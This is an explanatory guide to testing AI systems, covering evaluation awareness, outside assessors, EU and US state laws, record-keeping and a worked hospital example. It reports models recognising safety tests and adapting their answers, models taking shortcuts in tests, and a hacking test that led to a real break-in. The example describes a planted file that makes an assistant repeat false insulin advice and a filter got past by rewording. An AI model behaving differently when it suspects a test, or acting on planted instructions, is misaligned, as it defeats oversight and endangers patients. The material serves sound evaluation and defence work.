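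A scan can also miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like the four incidents described above. It found only three of them, because the fourth was in an overlooked set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The second scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

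Preventing shortcuts usually takes less work than finding them afterwards. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows only approved websites in hacking tests. It also rewrote its instructions, because some rules had been missing or too broad. If a rule is ambiguous, the score partly measures how each model interprets it. Testers then have to enforce the rules by discarding runs that broke them or marking those runs as failures, because otherwise the models that follow the rules are at a disadvantage.

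Clear rules can make a model more likely to suspect a test, though. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench warned the model that it would be monitored and could "fail the interview", which strongly suggests a test. This does little harm in a capability test, where the model should be told what counts as success, but a propensity test should contain only the instructions that the model would receive in real use.

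The hospital can quite easily make its tests realistic by reusing requests that staff typed during the pilot, giving the invented nurses ordinary names instead of "Test Nurse 1", and keeping the copy of the rota consistent. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. After the launch, the hospital should compare the assistant's error rate in real use with its test score. OpenAI similarly monitors its models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests.

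Testers should also report evaluation awareness beside the score. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview for sabotage, it named evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios as limitations of its findings. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, which normally puts the true rate of misbehaviour below about 3% with 95% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 43 runs and the testers count only the other 57, that upper bound rises to about 5%. If it suspected a test in 96, only four runs remain and the bound is about 53%. Excluding those runs is deliberately pessimistic, since the model may have behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, but the testers can't assume that without evidence.

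### Can behavioural tests still be trusted?

Some researchers think evaluation awareness seriously undermines behavioural testing. A safe model and a model that merely recognises tests can produce identical results, and more capable models will probably be better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the finished model isn't enough. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence at all.

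Others think developers can manage the problem by combining several kinds of evidence. The same report concludes that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems, though the conditions they depend on are likely to weaken. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low despite the model's evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that disputes other parts of Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) nevertheless lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

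Anthropic also tells Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If this worked, test awareness would be harmless, and testers wouldn't need to hide the test. But developers can't tell whether it works without measuring how behaviour changes with awareness, and Cheema found that this measurement was missing.

The pessimists are right that clean results from propensity tests are now weak evidence about the most capable models. Their argument is less convincing for other results. A model that takes a harmful action while it suspects a test has still shown that it can, and perhaps that it will. Most of the hospital's tests are also fairly safe from this problem, because recognising a test doesn't help an assistant find the current insulin policy.

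## Who should do the testing, and what do laws and codes require?

The people who build a system understand it best, but they also want it to succeed. Outside testers can judge it more freely but usually have less access to it. Large developers therefore tend to use several kinds of tester.

| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the system and its history | Everything the organisation has | Weakest, because the employer wants to launch | Salaries; cheap to call on often |
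| Hired specialist | Knows attacks or a subject, but has to learn the system | Whatever the client grants | Moderate; works to the client's scope and may hope for more work | A daily or fixed fee |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Has its own methods and can compare developers | Depends on the agreement | Stronger, if the developer controls neither its income nor what it publishes | Staff time and computing, sometimes a fee |
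| Government institute, such as UK AISI | Has security expertise, sometimes including secret information | Depends on the agreement | Free of the developer's money, but often reliant on its cooperation | Mostly public money |

The hospital can't expect a government institute to test its assistant, and doesn't need it to. Its own staff know the policies, and the specialist it hired for the red-team exercise has the skills they lack. Its supplier may need all four kinds of tester. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside help is especially useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise. For example, a developer can't easily check alone whether its model's advice about a nuclear weapon is right.

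### Separating builders from testers

Whoever builds an AI system shouldn't also mark its tests, just as accountants insist that whoever approves payments shouldn't audit them. This applies even if everyone is honest, because an engineer who has spent months on the search tool is likely to give it the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the hospital's IT engineer marks the final 50 answers and passes 48, exactly the pass mark. If a pharmacist would have failed just one of those 48, the assistant hasn't passed.

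An organisation can separate the two jobs without hiring anyone:

- The testers report to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch date.
- The builders don't see the held-back questions or mark the answers.
- The builders can correct factual mistakes in the test report but can't remove findings.
- The executive who approves the launch gets the report directly from the testers.

The builders should still explain the system to the testers and point out the parts they worry about. A company of five people may be too small for any of this, but it could exchange testers with a similar company or pay an outsider for a day to re-mark a random sample of answers.

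Separating teams within one organisation has limits, since everyone still works for the same chief executive. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that internal staff can do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original tests, but an outside customer cannot check whether they are.

### What outside assessors are for

The Forum lists three functions of outside assessment. One is *confirmation*, which means checking the developer's own work. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, assessors could rerun the tests and might find that the result depends on a small change in the prompt or on a scoring mistake. They could also review the method, for instance by asking whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. Or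 they could review the whole argument from the results to the decision, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

Each of these checks has a drawback. Someone who reviews only the method won't notice if the test software was broken. Someone who reviews only documents sees how the developer meant the safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work. Rerunning the tests avoids both problems, but it is expensive and requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original procedure.

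*Robustness* means testing the developer's conclusion by a different method. METR does this with its own tasks for autonomous work, and Apollo Research with its own tests for scheming. Trying to break the safeguards also counts. If two teams reach the same conclusion by different methods, a flaw in one test is less likely to have produced it.

*Supplementation* means lending the developer skills or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer's own team runs. This can greatly improve the test, but it isn't an independent check, because the specialist doesn't judge the developer's claims. A supplier that says it "worked with outside experts" may mean only this, so the hospital should ask which of the three functions the experts performed.

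The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that a model close to one might also benefit from robustness tests. This is sensible, although the developer usually decides how close the model is. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and its report describes what they do or have considered doing rather than a standard they must meet.

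### What each level of access permits

An evaluator's conclusions can't go further than its access.

| Access | What the tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | People with this much skill and time can get this much from the product | Whether the model lacks an ability or merely withheld it |
| Version about to go on sale, with safeguards | The same, in time for the developer to act on it | The effect of any later changes |
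| Version with few safeguards | The model can do at least this much | Whether further training would bring out more |
| Raw outputs and internal activity | Whether there are signs that the model recognised the test or hid an ability | How much this matters in real use |
| Internal documents, without the model | Whether the evidence, as described, supports the developer's decision | Whether the reported results are right |

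For example, an evaluator with only public access to Fable 5 could have measured the hacking ability of the older model that answers risky questions, rather than that of Fable 5 itself. Access to a version with few safeguards would prevent this mistake.

Developers and regulators differ on how much access assessors should have. The Forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, instead requires adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Both "necessary" and "adequate" are open to interpretation, and the developer will normally decide what they mean. An evaluator should therefore publish both the access it requested and the access it received.

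### What to put in the contract

An evaluator may see information that would help an attacker or a competitor, so a developer will want confidentiality. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. Such rules are reasonable for dangerous material. But an auditor who can't keep any notes will find it hard to defend a finding a year later, so the contract should state what the auditor may keep.

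Evaluators need confidentiality too, because a developer that can read their test questions can train its next model on them. The EU's code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing the model's inputs and outputs during an external test unless the evaluators expressly permit it.

Freedom to publish is harder to agree on. One workable arrangement gives the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct mistakes and ask for the removal of secrets or working attacks. The developer can't change the conclusions, and the published report marks any removals. Under a similar rule in the Illinois law, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

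The contract should also settle who pays if a test does damage, which UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 showed can happen with agents. A fair starting point is that the client accepts the risk of tests it has approved, and the tester accepts responsibility for carelessness or going beyond the agreed scope. Either party may need insurance.

Payment shouldn't depend on the result. Illinois forbids developers from making any part of an auditor's fee conditional on the findings. Even then, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and an organisation can reduce that problem by changing auditors every few years. Paying testers for each flaw rewards them for finding many small flaws instead of one serious flaw that takes a week to find.

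People who test a public product without a contract have the least protection. The developer may close their accounts, and in many countries accessing a computer system without permission is a crime, even for a good purpose. A developer can offer a *safe harbour*, a public promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting flaws privately. The promise binds only the developer, so it can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action.

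The Illinois law gives these testers little protection. Its whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover independent researchers. The hospital can easily protect a specialist it hires with the supplier's permission and a signed letter naming the systems, accounts and dates the hospital has approved.

### What the EU requires

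Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are the most advanced models on the market. These providers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began in August 2026.

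The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it or found another way to narrow the group.

The code is voluntary and offers one way to comply with the Act. Its Appendix 3 contains the most detailed requirements on testing in any of the laws and codes discussed here:

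- Results must be valid within the test, meaningful outside it, and reproducible. Signs of validity within the test include a large enough sample and keeping test questions out of the training data.
- Elicitation must meet the standard described earlier, which depends on likely misusers and expected use.
- Testers must examine the safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this test must be.
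- Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD or three years of relevant work would count as evidence.
- Teams must have enough access, information, computing power, staff and engineering help. They also need enough time, and the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

The code then requires qualified, independent external evaluators to test the model as well. "Independent" means they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reach their conclusions free of its control. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not count as independent of that developer.

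The first of two exemptions covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This resembles the relative capability assessment described earlier, and it saves evaluators from repeating work on weaker models. One weakness is that the reference can be a model that nobody outside the company has ever tested, provided it was already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 and the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

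The second exemption applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is practical because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that few evaluators would accept, then deciding for itself that the extra uncertainty was small.

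### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

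| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Own testing | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results for each new model | The same | The same |
| Outside testing | Describe the company's approach to using third parties, and report how far they were involved | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit |

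The California column relies on another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which found that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York matched California's requirements by replacing an earlier version of its law.

None of the three laws prescribes a particular test or a maximum score. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer defines its own thresholds, and if it doesn't follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, for example by committing only to "appropriate testing", which is hard to violate.

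The New York and Illinois laws make early outside testing a little easier. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model with evaluators before publishing a transparency report.

The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first US state AI law to require independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor must have relevant experience, including work with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. It must then publish the audit report, with its own redactions, within 30 days.

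This audit is narrower than the EU's external evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer that carefully follows a weak framework could get a good audit even if its model is dangerous. In the terms used above, Illinois requires a form of confirmation, while the EU's code requires something closer to robustness.

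### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York is still building the bodies that will enforce its law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the state's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and that large developers must register with the oversight office by 1 January. In all three states, the attorney general enforces the duties on testing and reporting. The New York office and its Illinois counterpart can also take action, after a hearing, against developers that fail to register or that submit false information. None of the three laws lets people harmed by a model sue under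 it.

Congress could change much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. A developer preparing for an Illinois audit in 2028 may therefore find that a federal one has replaced it. The Illinois law already lets developers comply through a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent,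 but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

### Most deployers fall outside these laws

The hospital has no duties under any of the rules described so far. It didn't train a frontier model, and the EU's code covers companies that provide models, not others that build systems from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers under New York's law. A company that retrains a frontier model on a large scale should take legal advice, because New York and Illinois both count later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold.

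Other laws still apply to the hospital, including those on patient data, employment and discrimination. If the hospital let the assistant interpret blood results, it might also have to comply with medical device rules. Some of these laws may require tests or a risk assessment, whichever model the assistant uses.

The frontier laws can still help the hospital as a customer. If its supplier is a large frontier developer, the supplier has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. But those summaries concern catastrophes, which in New York and Illinois means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. A wrong insulin dose for one patient is far below this level, so the hospital has to test for it itself.

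### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing point first to developers' conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, the threshold and what to publish, and it loses money if the result delays a release. Under a voluntary system, it can also choose a lenient evaluator or none at all. Requiring every large developer to test removes the commercial advantage of testing less than rivals.

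Some evidence suggests that voluntary practice is uneven. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 models, only three of the eight developers had described their elicitation measures, although the institute, a campaign group, could judge only what companies had published.

Industry's case rests largely on practical problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people have both elicitation skills and deep subject knowledge. Without technical standards, two competent evaluators may use such different methods that nobody can compare their results. Outside evaluators may also need access to a model with fewer safeguards, or to confidential details of how it works, and each additional person with access is a security risk. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety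 bill*, some industry groups still opposed the audits when the bill passed.

Evaluators are in short supply. The EU's code allows for this in its second exemption, and Illinois delayed its audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But the shortage is a better argument for a delay than for having no duty at all, because few people will set up an auditing firm until somebody has to hire one.

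The lack of standards is a stronger objection, because a law that prescribed today's methods could force developers to keep running tests that no longer provide much information. SWE-bench Verified went from a leading benchmark to a discredited one in less than two years. The EU's code largely avoids this problem because it requires valid tests, with adequate time and access to run them, but doesn't name any benchmark.

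An outside test of Mythos 5 caused harm, but so did OpenAI's internal hacking tests, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face. These incidents don't show that in-house testing is safer, but they are reasons to require all testers to use secure environments.

The case for compulsory outside testing is strong for models close to a dangerous threshold, because a biased result could do the most damage there and only a handful of companies would need an evaluator. The case is much weaker for ordinary deployers. If every hospital had to hire an independent evaluator for an AI assistant for staff, the few good evaluators would have less time for frontier models, and many hospitals would get a certificate from someone less competent to test the assistant than their own pharmacist.

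## How should the work be recorded, and what follows from the results?

An organisation needs four records of its testing. An auditor who arrives a year after a test can check only what the testers wrote down, and a new IT manager depends on the same notes to tell whether an old fault has come back.

| Record | When people write it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the test | The decision and the claim, the system version, the questions or attacks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold |
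| Log | During the test | Model version, provider, settings, prompts, version of the test code, and full transcripts with the grader's marks |
| Register of findings | From the first finding to the last retest | For each fault: what happened, how often, how serious it is, who owns it, the repair and the retest |
| Report | After the test | What the testers did and found, how certain the results are, what they left out, and the claim the results support |

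The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the transcripts of the grading model as well as those of the model under test. It also recommends labelling each run with its purpose, such as debugging, tuning or the final test. Without labels, someone could later report the best trial run as the result, perhaps by mistake.

Manual attacks are harder to record because testers tend to note their successes and forget their failures, and calculating a success rate requires both. J-AISI suggests sending the testers' traffic through a proxy, a program between the tester and the system that saves everything passing through it. The log will contain working attacks, so the hospital should limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

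### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistering a test means fixing a dated plan before seeing any results. The Frontier Model Forum says the plan may specify the format of the expected results, as well as the questions, scoring and statistics mentioned earlier. Preregistration makes it harder for testers to hunt for a result they like or change the criteria afterwards. The Network calls it best practice and recommends that a team write and approve a draft report of the results before connecting the model. Writing the draft with blanks for the numbers helps the team find out whether any result would change its decision.

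The Forum's reason for sometimes avoiding it is that many flaws in a test appear only during the run. Suppose the hospital's plan counts an answer as faulty if it gives a dose that the current policy doesn't contain. The assistant then answers a question about an adult with the dose for a child, and the answer passes because the policy contains that dose. The hospital should correct the rule, date the change and report the score under both versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, similarly lists where it departed from its registered plan.

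Preregistration offers less protection in AI testing than in medicine, where doctors register a trial before its data exist. A tester can query a released model at any time, so they can try 50 prompts, pick the one that gives the best score, and only then register the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses.

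Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter remedy. The researcher registers the plan and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with set-ups that had produced false findings in two research tasks. Across 20 models, the false finding did not reappear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other. Some of that is probably luck, because in one task a result only three percentage points above the true value counted as a false finding, and with 100 items chance can easily produce a gap of that size.

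Thomas and colleagues wrote for researchers who use models to label data, but the hospital can also apply their idea by registering its tests for the supplier's next model before that model arrives. For the current model, the 50 held-back questions serve much the same purpose.

### What a report should contain

The most detailed checklist for published results is STREAM, a reporting standard developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). It covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological dangers, though most of its questions would suit other subjects. It assesses only how well a report describes a test, so a thorough report of a bad test would still score well.

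| Part | Main questions for the report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger does the test concern? What result would rule it in or out? What does a typical question look like? |
| Construction and grading | How many questions are there, and of what type? Who or what graded the answers, and did anyone check the grader? |
| Elicitation | Which exact version did the testers use, with which safeguards, and how did they try to improve its performance? |
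| Performance | What were the average or best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many runs were there? |
| Comparison | How well did people do on the same test, and who were they? If nobody took it, why not? |
| Interpretation | What do the developers conclude, and what would have proved them wrong? How long did they have to study the results before release, and did anyone disagree? |

A developer can copy most of these answers from the log. The last row is harder to fill in, because nobody can honestly say after the test what would have proved them wrong. The answer about time is also revealing, because results that arrive the evening before a launch are unlikely to delay it.

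*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 23 criteria in STREAM. Each of 16 criteria was met in full or in part by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. For any single test, Google's report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

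An omission in a report can mislead readers about a model's progress. OpenAI's report used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's makers later ran both models on their harder version, which requires the model to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used, but readers couldn't tell from the report that this choice might hide an improvement.

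Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM. The three reports came out before it did, so the comparison shows where the reports lacked detail, not which companies broke a rule. It also makes the industry look more thorough than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed, and some companies had published nothing comparable for their leading models.

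*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a broader audit, found even less detail. It collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published results left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the temperature or the limit on output length. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the automated collection didn't read.

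Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result reported by only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, just over half showed differences above 5%, the audit's threshold for a warning sign. A single published score therefore deserves some suspicion, even if nobody has contradicted it. The hospital could send its supplier a few of STREAM's questions, starting with those about the exact version, the safeguards and the number of runs.

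### What to keep from the public

Some details in test reports would help people who want to do harm. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of disclosure for biology tests.

| Who may see it | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general method, who took part, the models tested, a harmless example task, the main findings and the limitations |
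| Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies | Complete threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how the testers enhanced the model |
| Only those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

How much to disclose can depend on the result. Naming the tested model is normally right, but if the test reveals a serious weakness, attackers can learn from the name which model to use. The brief also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim their model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because reassuring claims most need checking, and the details of a failed attempt to elicit the ability usually reveal less that attackers could use.

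Readers can't check the details a developer withholds from a report, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report. The statement is most useful if the third party lists what it saw and says whether it agrees with the conclusion. The hospital can do the same on a small scale by having its data-protection officer read the full log and including the officer's statement in the summary for staff.

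STREAM and the Forum disagree about how much detail on elicitation to publish. STREAM asks for enough to judge how hard the testers tried, while the Forum would share most of this only with trusted experts. The Forum admits that many experts wanted it public, and suggests publishing at least the hours spent and the general techniques used. That is a reasonable minimum, because without it readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the testers.

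Some gaps in public reports have causes other than secrecy. The Forum's brief recommends that these reports include one example question, with anything hazardous removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to the Forum, but all three published their reports without such an example within about three months of the brief.

### A finding from discovery to retest

On the seventh day of the hospital's red-team exercise, the outside specialist tested the planted document. The hospital's register describes the result like this. (All the details are invented.)

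| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Somebody who can upload documents plants false advice about insulin, and a nurse asks about insulin |
| System version | Model of 14 January, instructions version 12, filter version 5, document index of 2 February |
| What happened | The search tool fetched the planted file, and the assistant presented its advice as hospital policy |
| How often | The tool fetched the file for 31 of 50 answers, and 9 answers repeated the advice |
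| Did the operators notice? | No |
| Severity | High: 5 out of 6 (feasibility 2, impact 3) |
| Owner | The assistant's manager |
| First repair | The engineer adds the false sentence to the filter |
| First retest, 15 February | Original file: 0 of 50 answers. Reworded file: 8 of 50. The finding stays open |
| Second repair | The search tool can read only files that a policy owner has approved |
| Second retest, 22 February | The specialist uploads ten new files from five types of account, and the search tool finds none of them. Original procedure: 0 of 50 |
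| Remaining risk | A policy owner approves a false or mistaken file |
| Accepted by | The medical director, by name, until 1 September |

The first repair was a filter that blocked one sentence, so the specialist got past it by rewording the advice in the file. Only the second repair removed the cause, which was that any member of staff with upload rights could give the assistant a document to read.

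Chance can also make a useless repair look successful. Before any repair, 9 of 50 answers (18%) repeated the advice. If the engineer had changed nothing and then checked five answers, all five would have been clean about 37% of the time (0.82⁵). A retest should therefore repeat the original procedure in full, then add variations that the engineer hasn't seen.

The retest should also include ordinary questions, because fixes can have side effects. Under the new rule, the assistant has no access to a revised policy until the policy's owner approves it. If approval takes two days, the wards get the old advice until then. The hospital can rerun its 200 staff questions to check whether normal answers have got worse, and give policy owners a deadline for approvals.

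J-AISI recommends repairing in stages, with emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. The filter was a sensible emergency measure because the engineer could add it within an hour, but closing the finding at that point would have been a mistake. J-AISI also advises combining several defences, such as checks on the model's inputs and outputs, because a language model doesn't always behave the same way and no single measure is certain to work. The hospital could add an alert for uploaded files that mention a medicine.

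### From the findings to a decision

The last five of J-AISI's 15 steps lead from the attacks to the repairs:

- **Step 11:** The attack planner analyses the results and discusses the likely damage with the departments concerned.
- **Step 12:** The planner writes a report, and the system's manager checks it for factual errors.
- **Step 13:** The manager writes the final report, which adds the effect on the organisation's work.
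- **Step 14:** The manager draws up an improvement plan, and senior management approves it.
- **Step 15:** Management follows the progress of the repairs, and somebody confirms that they worked, if necessary through another red-team exercise.

This procedure has two weak points. The manager responsible for the system writes the version that executives read and could play down a finding without meaning to, so the hospital should attach the specialist's report unchanged. Under J-AISI's guidance, the red team also disbands once management approves the plan, before anyone has shown that the repairs work. The hospital has already used the specialist's six days, so it has to pay for a seventh day to retest the system.

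Organisations rank their findings to decide what to repair first. The hospital has three. The pharmacist found a dose from a superseded policy in 3 of 200 answers to the nurses' questions, and this finding scores 6. The planted document scores 5. The specialist also got the assistant to print its standing instructions, which contain no secrets, and this finding scores 4. J-AISI warns against ignoring weaknesses like this last one, because they do no direct harm but can help an attacker with the next attempt.

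To fix the wrong doses, the engineer removes all 300 superseded policies from the index. The pharmacist then marks the answers to 40 new questions, each asked five times, and finds no wrong dose. With only 40 questions tested, up to about 7% of such questions could still produce a wrong dose, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

The Forum advises developers to keep this decision separate from the testing. The person who makes it needs the authority to stop a release, enough standing to weigh safety against other priorities, and formal responsibility for the residual risk. If a committee shares the responsibility, each member can assume that someone else has examined the evidence closely. The hospital chooses its medical director, who can stop the launch and doesn't report to the IT department.

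The medical director accepts the remaining risk from planted documents but not the risk of a wrong dose. The assistant may open to all staff on 1 March only if it answers questions about doses with a link to the current policy and never states a dose itself. This is another change to the system, so the system must be retested with the nurses' questions.

After that retest, the IT department drafts a notice that begins, "The assistant is safe." The tests support something longer:

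> In February, five clerks each had an afternoon to try to open the personnel folder through the assistant. None succeeded, although four got into a copy whose access rule had been deliberately broken. The real folder's access rule has not changed since. After repairs, the assistant found none of ten planted files, and it gave a link instead of a dose in all 200 answers to 40 nurses' questions. Nobody tested later versions of the model or what an outsider with a stolen password could do.

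Each sentence states who did the testing, what they tried and at what scale, so readers can see which concerns it addresses and the next tester can see where to start.

Large developers' decisions can follow the same course. According to OpenAI's recent announcements about its Astra model, described earlier, the tests changed the release conditions because the model's cyber capability called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI ran the process and made the decision itself, so its account shows that results can alter a developer's plans, but not whether an independent judge would have demanded more.

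### When to test again

A result applies to one version of a system in one setting. These events should reopen the question:

| Event | What may change | What the hospital reruns |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Anything, including accuracy and refusals | All the tests |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as shift swaps | A wrong answer can become a wrong action | The agent tests, on a copy of the rota |
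| The assistant gets a new data source, such as a list of medicines | It can reach new errors and new secrets | The access rule and the planted document |
| A new group starts using it, such as agency nurses | They ask different questions and may not recognise a wrong answer | The nurses' questions, written by the new users, and the access rule from their accounts |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | A defence that held in February may fail | That attack, with variations |

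Some changes come without notice, for example when the company serving the model changes its configuration. The hospital could ask the assistant the same 50 questions every Monday and review any answer that changes from right to wrong.

Results go out of date even if the system does not change, so the medical director's acceptance expires on 1 September, in line with the Forum's advice on expiry dates.

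### Reports from outside, and incidents

Once 1,200 people use the assistant, they will find faults that the testers missed. The hospital should make these easy to report, for example with a button under each answer that saves the conversation and the system version. The assistant's manager reads the reports every day, enters the real faults in the register and tells whoever reported each one what happened to it. If a fault comes from the model rather than the hospital's documents or instructions, the manager reports it to the supplier.

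Developers need the same arrangement for reports from outsiders, with a public contact address, a safe harbour of the kind described earlier, and a named team that must reply. A useful report contains the exact input, the model version, the date, and the number of successful attempts.

A jailbreak for one company's model may also work on another's. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Forum published in May 2026, says that this has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples. So far the arrangement covers only six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

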